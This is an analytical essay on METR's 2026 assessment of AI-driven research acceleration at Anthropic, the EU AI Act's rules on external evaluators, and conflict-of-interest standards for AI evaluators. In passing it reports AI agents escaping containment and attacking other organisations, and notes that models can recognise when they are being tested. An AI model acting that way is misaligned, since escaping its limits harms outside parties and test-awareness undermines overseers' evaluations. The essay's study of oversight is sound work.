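In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the drop in confidence to the saturation of the company's best task-based tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

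### What METR could see

Anthropic had separately invited METR to look at its data. METR's staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and historical data on how efficiently its training methods used that power. METR also saw headcounts, records of which staff had contributed to progress, code volumes, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

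METR had far more information this time than when it reviewed the February survey, but it depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. They met METR's staff frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Without them, METR might have misread the records. But relying on them made METR less independent in gathering its evidence than in drawing its conclusions, and it could have missed a mistake that both researchers made.

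### From test scores to a pace of progress

The part of the estimate that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's index, the AECI, which is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's method resembles the statistics of school exams, which Stewart and colleagues also used in their study of harmful refusal. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. Statisticians choose the values that make the formula

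expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

fit the real scores as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones take over.

The next step is to plot ability against time and compare the slopes before and after October 2025. METR found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

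Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

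A ratio of slopes is only meaningful if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and it's hard to say what would confirm that. The index also covers only benchmark tasks, which need answers that someone can mark consistently, as in coding problems with known solutions. It therefore leaves out most work in which a person first has to decide what the problem is, so METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

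Messier work may have sped up less, but the index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

Based on all its evidence, METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is a judgement, unlike the interval around 1.9, which was calculated statistically. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the conclusion, but with considerable uncertainty and some disagreement.

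### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to add computing power faster. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

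This is the least certain of METR's main figures. Many things changed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, so the timing is suggestive at most. The public version of the assessment also omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

Staff opinion points the same way but is hard to use. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. The two figures can still be compatible. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is similarly cautious about code, describing an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer as "almost certainly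 an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Objections to the estimate

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the trend line allows for such a jump, progress since then has been only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's August report partly supports him, since the company had also concluded that AI did not cause the Mythos jump.

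METR, however, repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. Mowshowitz thinks it was defensible to read the released models as showing a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones make this reading untenable. He may be right, but his argument relies heavily on a few recent models that no outsider can test.

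Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If that early rate was a fifth below normal, the true ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

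Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered Ord differently. He pointed out that the test scores were just the one part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left visible, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is the best reply to Ord's objection, which is itself the best one made in public, but the public can't see the evidence it relies on.

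### What the August report got right and wrong

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. The first review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, a risk whose rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. The second, published with the assessment on 5 November, covered automated research. For that review, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

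Rodriguez gives a number for the gap. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In September, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Estimate | Who made it, and from what |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic, August risk report |
| 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's private figures |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 |
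| About 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, benchmark index with unreleased models |
| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR, all its evidence |
| About 1.4 | Toby Ord, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos |

Anthropic's sentence was literally true on those figures, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it described them poorly. "Less than a factor of 2" covers 1.1 as well as 1.97, much as "unlikely" in the staff survey covered everything from 0% to 50%, and readers needed to know that the company was almost at its own threshold. Anthropic did get the direction right, reporting that AI was speeding up its research significantly, that it was running out of tests and that it had less confidence in its rating.

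Some of the difference between August and November comes from new evidence. Two of the three recent internal models had not finished training when the August report's coverage ended in mid-July, so Anthropic can't be blamed for leaving them out. But METR's criticism was about what the company's data already showed.

None of these measurements is precise enough to settle whether the pace has doubled. A testing laboratory faced with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would need a decision rule agreed in advance. Anthropic would fall just under the threshold if the rule used the central estimate, and well over it if the rule used the upper end. Using the upper end makes more sense for an early warning, because adding extra security a few months too soon does much less harm than adding it too late.

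The policy's wording about causes complicates this further. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, short of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside the policy, still thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold.

Soon after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company based this decision on its current rate of progress and on what it expected from its next models. The August claim concerned only progress up to that point, so a decision based partly on a forecast does not withdraw that claim. Outsiders also have even less evidence to check a forecast against. The company said it was evaluating the implications but had not yet said what it would do in response.

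### Evidence the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. The public version therefore includes METR's conclusion that it saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but not the analysis supporting it. METR says its view on bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

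Earlier outside reviews of Anthropic had left much less hidden. In its 2025 review of the pilot sabotage report, METR judged that Anthropic's stated reasons justified its redactions on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, had no redactions important to its conclusions except those METR disclosed.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He thought the company had made the right decision, but said it was still weighing it. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis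 within weeks.

The roadmap argument is serious. A rival would learn a lot from a list of which methods had worked and which expected shortages had not occurred, and faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger METR was investigating. But the same facts are usually commercially valuable, so a reader can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. Anthropic could at least label each redaction with its reason and let METR say whether it agreed.

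METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers have to trust METR's skill at interpreting an unfamiliar kind of evidence as well as its honesty, and they have no record of similar judgements for comparison. Accurate reporting would be enough if the hidden pages contained one clear measurement, but METR says that much of the evidence allows several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

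Two things count in METR's favour. It expected that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns, so its finding did not simply confirm its assumptions. McCandlish also wrote that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusion, and METR reported that Anthropic's public account had understated the acceleration. However, a company about to sell shares may not mind hearing that its progress has doubled, so the finding is less clearly against Anthropic's interests than it first appears.

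### Other ways to check the finding

Full publication would allow the strongest check, because anyone could rerun the analysis, try another starting date or look for a cause that METR had missed. Tadepalli's test shows that outsiders will do this work when they have data. But full publication would be irreversible, and it probably wouldn't produce agreement, since the people who have seen the evidence interpret it so differently. Publishing the redacted pages after a year or two would reveal less to rivals, who may have found many of the methods by then, but it would come too late to help with decisions about the current models.

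Anthropic could instead give a second assessor the same access, as in a comparison between testing laboratories. The new team would have to commit to its estimates of the pace and of AI's share before seeing METR's private reasoning. If it also arrived at a pace of about 2 and a share of about 80%, METR's interpretation would be much more credible. If it arrived at 1.4 and 40%, the public would learn how much the estimates depend on the assessor. A second team would not catch records that Anthropic had withheld or got wrong, especially if the same two researchers explained the data to both teams. The assessment would also take weeks of the researchers' time.

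A government body with legal powers could go further, because it could demand the missing records without an invitation. It could also examine several companies, which would help to show whether Anthropic had been catching up or the whole industry had accelerated. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to see the full METR report. Officials can protect commercial secrets by law, but few of them have the skills to interpret this evidence, and the public would still have to trust someone else's reading of it. An inquiry would also depend on political interest, and KSL reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

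A second assessor seems the best way to address the immediate problem, which is that so much depends on one organisation's reading of ambiguous evidence. Government access would be better for finding out whether the evidence was complete. Without either, METR could make a smaller improvement by publishing, without names, each staff member's estimate of the pace of progress, on which they disagreed. Ten estimates between 1.8 and 2.2 would show much closer agreement than ten spread evenly between 1.3 and 3, and publishing them should reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

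## European rules on who may assess an AI model

METR could see Anthropic's data only because Anthropic had invited it. In the European Union, a public authority can now demand such evidence under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based.

The EU AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately, with different rules on who may assess each. A company that sells a system for a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, must show that the system meets a set of requirements. A company that develops a very capable general-purpose model, the kind that powers chatbots and agents, must assess and reduce the model's risks.

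### High-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) must check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider usually does this check, known as a conformity assessment, alone under a procedure called internal control. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the provider checks its system and documents against every requirement, keeps the technical documentation complete and manages quality throughout the system's life.

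The other procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
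| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as lifts | Whoever that law requires | 2 August 2028 |

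A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has officially recognised as a way of meeting a law. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains that following such standards lets the provider of a biometric system carry out its own assessment. If no such standards exist, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* requires assessment by a notified body, unless the Commission has issued its own specifications instead.

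An agreed standard can therefore replace the outside assessor. A testing laboratory would find this odd, because a standard does not show whether whoever applies it is competent or impartial.

If the assessment procedure for a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities requires a notified body, the European Commission's *Article 43* gives that role to the market surveillance authority, a public supervisor. Other providers may choose any notified body.

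The bank's agent probably isn't on the high-risk list if it only answers questions and makes payments that customers request. It would be on the list if the bank used it to decide who gets a loan, but the provider could still assess it without an outside certifier. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by outside certifiers' limited experience with AI, and describes it as suitable for an initial phase.

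Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Notified bodies need enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, and enough in-house expertise to judge any work they contract out. They must also keep what they learn confidential, except where the law requires disclosure.

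Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU announced the new dates in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The aim was to have the necessary standards and support in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). For biometrics, the delay probably also means fewer compulsory outside assessments, because more providers will have standards to follow when the rules begin.

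Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes two other relevant changes in the amendments. Notified bodies must accept simplified technical documentation from more companies, including a new category of "small mid-cap" firms. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

### The most capable general-purpose models

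Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its risks, but the article doesn't require an outsider to take part.

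The relevant rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the chapter. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They do a full assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and revisit it if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

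In a full assessment, the company tests the model itself and has independent external evaluators test it too. An evaluator counts as adequately qualified if it has:

- significant expertise in the particular risk, and skill and experience in testing models
- suitable protection for sensitive information
- an agreement to keep commercial secrets, if it needs to see any.

The Code links an assessor's expertise to a particular risk, which is a little like a laboratory's scope of accreditation. METR, which said it lacked expertise in biological weapons, might qualify to assess loss of control but not biological risks. The Code is vaguer about proof of expertise, suggesting that testing teams have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published test method, or three years' work in the field. None of these shows that someone can apply a given method to a given model, which a laboratory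 would have to demonstrate.

Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions. A single fee therefore doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator, but a contract that supplied most of its income probably would.

The company must also provide adequate access, information, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had four with Astra. Both periods were very short by that standard, although a company may also use other evaluators who get longer.

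The Code requires external validity, which it describes as making results usable "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world, but that record isn't evidence that the results hold in real use. The rules on updating an assessment are stronger. New tools, new uses and developments that undermine external validity are all reasons to revisit it. A company that had assessed a model only as a chatbot would have to reassess it if banks began connecting it to their payment systems.

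A company can do without external evaluators in two cases, one of which is that it can't find any who qualify. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much to allow. Evaluators must also agree to confidentiality to count as qualified, so a company could offer terms that good evaluators refuse and then report that it found nobody. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which could ask to see the terms.

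### When an old assessment covers a new model

The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe", but the conditions fall well short of proof. For each risk, the company has to conclude that:

1. it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
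2. the new model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
3. it knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

A company can reasonably rely on an earlier evaluation when a new model is similar enough to the one tested, just as a laboratory that has validated a test for river water doesn't validate it again for each bottle. Suppose a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested for biological risk. If it trained both models in the same way, gave them the same tools and found that the smaller one did clearly worse on hard biology tests, the company would probably learn little from a second full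 evaluation.

But the Code allows the exemption in much weaker cases. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before 10 July 2025 and the company has no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Outsiders may never have tested such a model, so there may be no earlier external assessment to extend. Its record in public use provides some evidence of safety, but mostly about common failures.

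The Code also does not clearly stop developers from using an exempted model as the reference for exempting the next one. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the last on a relevant test, each step would look minor, but the tenth would score ten points higher than the only model outsiders had examined. The AI Office could close this gap by accepting only externally evaluated models as references.

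Equal scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and both models answer 60% correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the knowledge that matters, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, so the new model could actually be almost ten points better. Giving both models the same questions narrows this range. Otherwise, it would take about 18,000 questions to reduce the margin to one point. The Code asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error. A company that applied this properly would require the new model to score clearly below the reference or use a much larger test, and a saturated benchmark would be useless for this purpose.

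The third condition depends on what the company knows, and a company that has barely studied a model's tendencies will know of few differences. Two models with equal abilities can also differ in how well they recognise that they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much better at this than Sonnet 4.5. A behaviour test that worked on the older model might fail on the newer one even if their benchmark scores matched.

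The exemption is therefore easier to defend for risks that depend mainly on what a model can do, such as helping a novice with biology, than for loss of control, which also depends on what the model tends to do. The Code's similarity criterion applies to each risk separately, so a company could claim the exemption for biology and still bring in outsiders to test for loss of control.

Nobody has to approve a company's claim that its model is similarly safe to another before the model is released. The company explains the claim in a report that the AI Office receives by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, and the interim version doesn't have to include the explanation. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report if the model is similarly safe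 for the risks in question, so other researchers may have no chance to dispute the comparison.

### How the AI Office proposes to judge evaluators

On 15 July 2026 the AI Office held an online workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed the Office's proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The criteria closely follow the Code's definitions.

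Participants were mostly positive but raised some concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence, which are probably the hardest parts to score. An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on a company for early access, as METR has acknowledged about itself. The AI Office published its report on 21 October and said it contains the office's current views, which may change.

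A score makes it easier to compare evaluators, but adding qualification and independence into one total would be a mistake. If the AI Office gave up to ten points for each, an excellent laboratory controlled by the developer might get nine and two, the same total as a moderately skilled and fairly independent one with five and six. A minimum for each would prevent great skill from making up for a serious conflict of interest.

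Evaluators also helped shape the criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience testing these models or a strong record of writing about such tests. That was sensible, because few others understand the work, but some participants will presumably want good scores under the system they discussed.

The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission appoints for its own investigations. Draft rules for these experts have raised the question of cooling-off periods, the time someone must wait after working for a company before assessing it. Future of Life Institute (2026) criticised a version that looked back only 12 months for shared ownership, staff, contracts and other ties. It pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for drug companies in the previous three years and restricts those who have done consultancy.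 A longer period would make the experts more independent, but AI is a young field, and many people who understand the newest models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue for accrediting evaluators and giving them access to models' internals. An official list of accredited evaluators would make it harder for a company to say it couldn't find one. The list would be more useful if each entry named the risks and types of test the evaluator had shown it could handle.

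### What is binding, and what has happened so far

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conformity assessment of high-risk systems | Binding law, but not yet in application |
| Article 55 duties for the most capable models | Binding since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary; an accepted way to show compliance |
| AI Office's workshop report | Guidance that the AI Office may revise |

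The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed still have to meet Article 55, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions. If those fail, it has powers that no outside evaluator working under a contract can match. It can demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model itself when a company's information is insufficient,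 or to investigate systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office's access can include source code.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but some of them develop the most advanced models.

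In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had accessed the internet and attacked other organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was studying the replies.

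### Too few assessors, or too many exemptions

Industry critics argued during the drafting that the time, computing power and engineering support the Code required companies to give outside evaluators went far beyond normal practice, and that frequent reports would take staff away from safety work. The requirements could delay a release. A company that searched for an evaluator for 20 business days and then allowed 20 more for the tests would need eight weeks, longer than many developers leave between finishing a model and releasing it. But a company can search while it is still training the model, which removes about half of the delay.

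The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If each released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four risks, they would need 60 to 180 evaluations. A team that took 20 business days over each could do about 12 a year, so 5 to 15 full-time teams would be enough. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop, so that number seems achievable, but some of those organisations may not run tests, few can assess biological weapons risks, and companies often release models at about the same time.

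Other critics think the rules already leave too much to companies. In November 2026 three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results and computing power used. Their description fits the Code, under which the company chooses its evaluators, decides whether a new model is similar to an old one, and judges whether it searched hard enough.

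Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the AI Office checks, and it has few people to do so. The drafting chairs supported a proposal for 100 staff in its AI safety unit. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people at the office were working on AI safety.

The AI Office can't repeat every assessment with a staff of that size, but it could pick a few exempted models at random each year and commission full external tests of them. It could also request more test transcripts, since the Code requires companies to submit at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation and many more if asked. If a model that a company had called similarly safe proved clearly more dangerous than its reference, the AI Office would have grounds to reject the exemption, and other companies would have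 a reason to leave a wider margin.

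## Terms for evaluators working inside AI companies

In the United States, outside evaluators still see mostly what AI companies choose to show them. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and a wave of similar admissions followed. In September, the companies promised evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators, with continuing access inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge, promising evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

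On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document at the White House. According to NPR, they agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

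### What the evaluators asked for

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Six days after Altman's pledge, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter initially had more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Transluce's *Governance* page later reported more than 200.

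The letter recommends AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard that the Forum had published in December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. The table combines the letter with AEF-1's clauses on conflicts of interest.

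| Matter | The Forum's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | No AI company owns or governs the evaluator, and the company under assessment has no organisational or financial control over it | Letter; AEF-1, 2.2 |
| Competitors' shares | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in it | AEF-1, 2.4(3) |
| Payment | No payment or reward depends on the findings, and the evaluator has no other significant business with the companies | Letter |
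| Employment | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the assessed company or a direct competitor | AEF-1, 2.4(5) |
| Editorial control | The evaluator has full control; the company may only redact, within a time limit and on listed grounds | Letter |
| Access | The same as senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, plus private conversations with staff | Letter |
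| Disclosure | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts of interest, its methods, its findings and the terms of its access | Letter; AEF-1, 2.4 |

The letter further demands that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. METR's November assessment of Anthropic could have benefited from such a second opinion. The letter also demands that companies protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including through funding that continues even after such results.

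The permitted grounds for redaction include intellectual property, which would probably have covered much of what Anthropic cut from that assessment.

Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among those who wrote AEF-1. All three organisations now have arrangements with Anthropic or OpenAI. The evaluators are well placed to know which terms cause trouble in practice, but they also have an interest in rules they can meet.

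Outsiders can't easily check whether an evaluator meets these terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects using the AEF-1 standard. Because contracts are usually secret, its researchers had to judge access and independence from public documents. They also found that AEF-1 fitted some projects badly, because it was designed for outside evaluations of a developer's system.

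An evaluator could also meet every condition in the table and still use a chat test to assess an agent, because none of the conditions concerns whether the method works.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed public criticism of these rules, in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps ties between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's members. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

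His simplest objection is about timing. The question on the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

In one case Bak-Coleman describes, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR had disclosed the talks in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source. Clause 2.4 also covers, in general terms, whether the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a job offer from the assessed company surely counts as one. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the principle behind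 it, but an evaluator less open than METR could complete the checklist honestly without readers learning of such talks. Bak-Coleman also cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered. The report's checklist did not mention that person's recent employment there.

The Forum could easily fix this by adding recent jobs, consultancy and pending offers to the question. It is harder to decide whether people with these ties should take part at all. A four-year ban would face the same shortage of experts as Europe's cooling-off periods, so disclosure seems the better general rule, with a ban for anyone who is negotiating a job with the company during the assessment.

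Family ties raise a similar problem. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is assessing her company, she offers him a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no checklist question would reveal any of this. The general disclosure clause would, if the brother took it seriously. METR has disclosed close personal ties between its staff and people at AI companies, so evaluators can evidently disclose such ties without naming anyone.

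Clause 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the company under assessment from controlling the assessor, but it doesn't mention the company's competitors. Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, is now an assessor at OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar it from the work. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

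Evaluators' donors are further from the work, but Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows them to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with the same links to BP and Shell. This is a fair question about public confidence, and he applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider told of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

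It is less clear which way the money would bias an evaluator. Many of these charities support work on AI because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger. But the same donor's shares would give a reason to play it down. Readers can't weigh either influence unless they know about it, which is a good argument for disclosing large donors' holdings.

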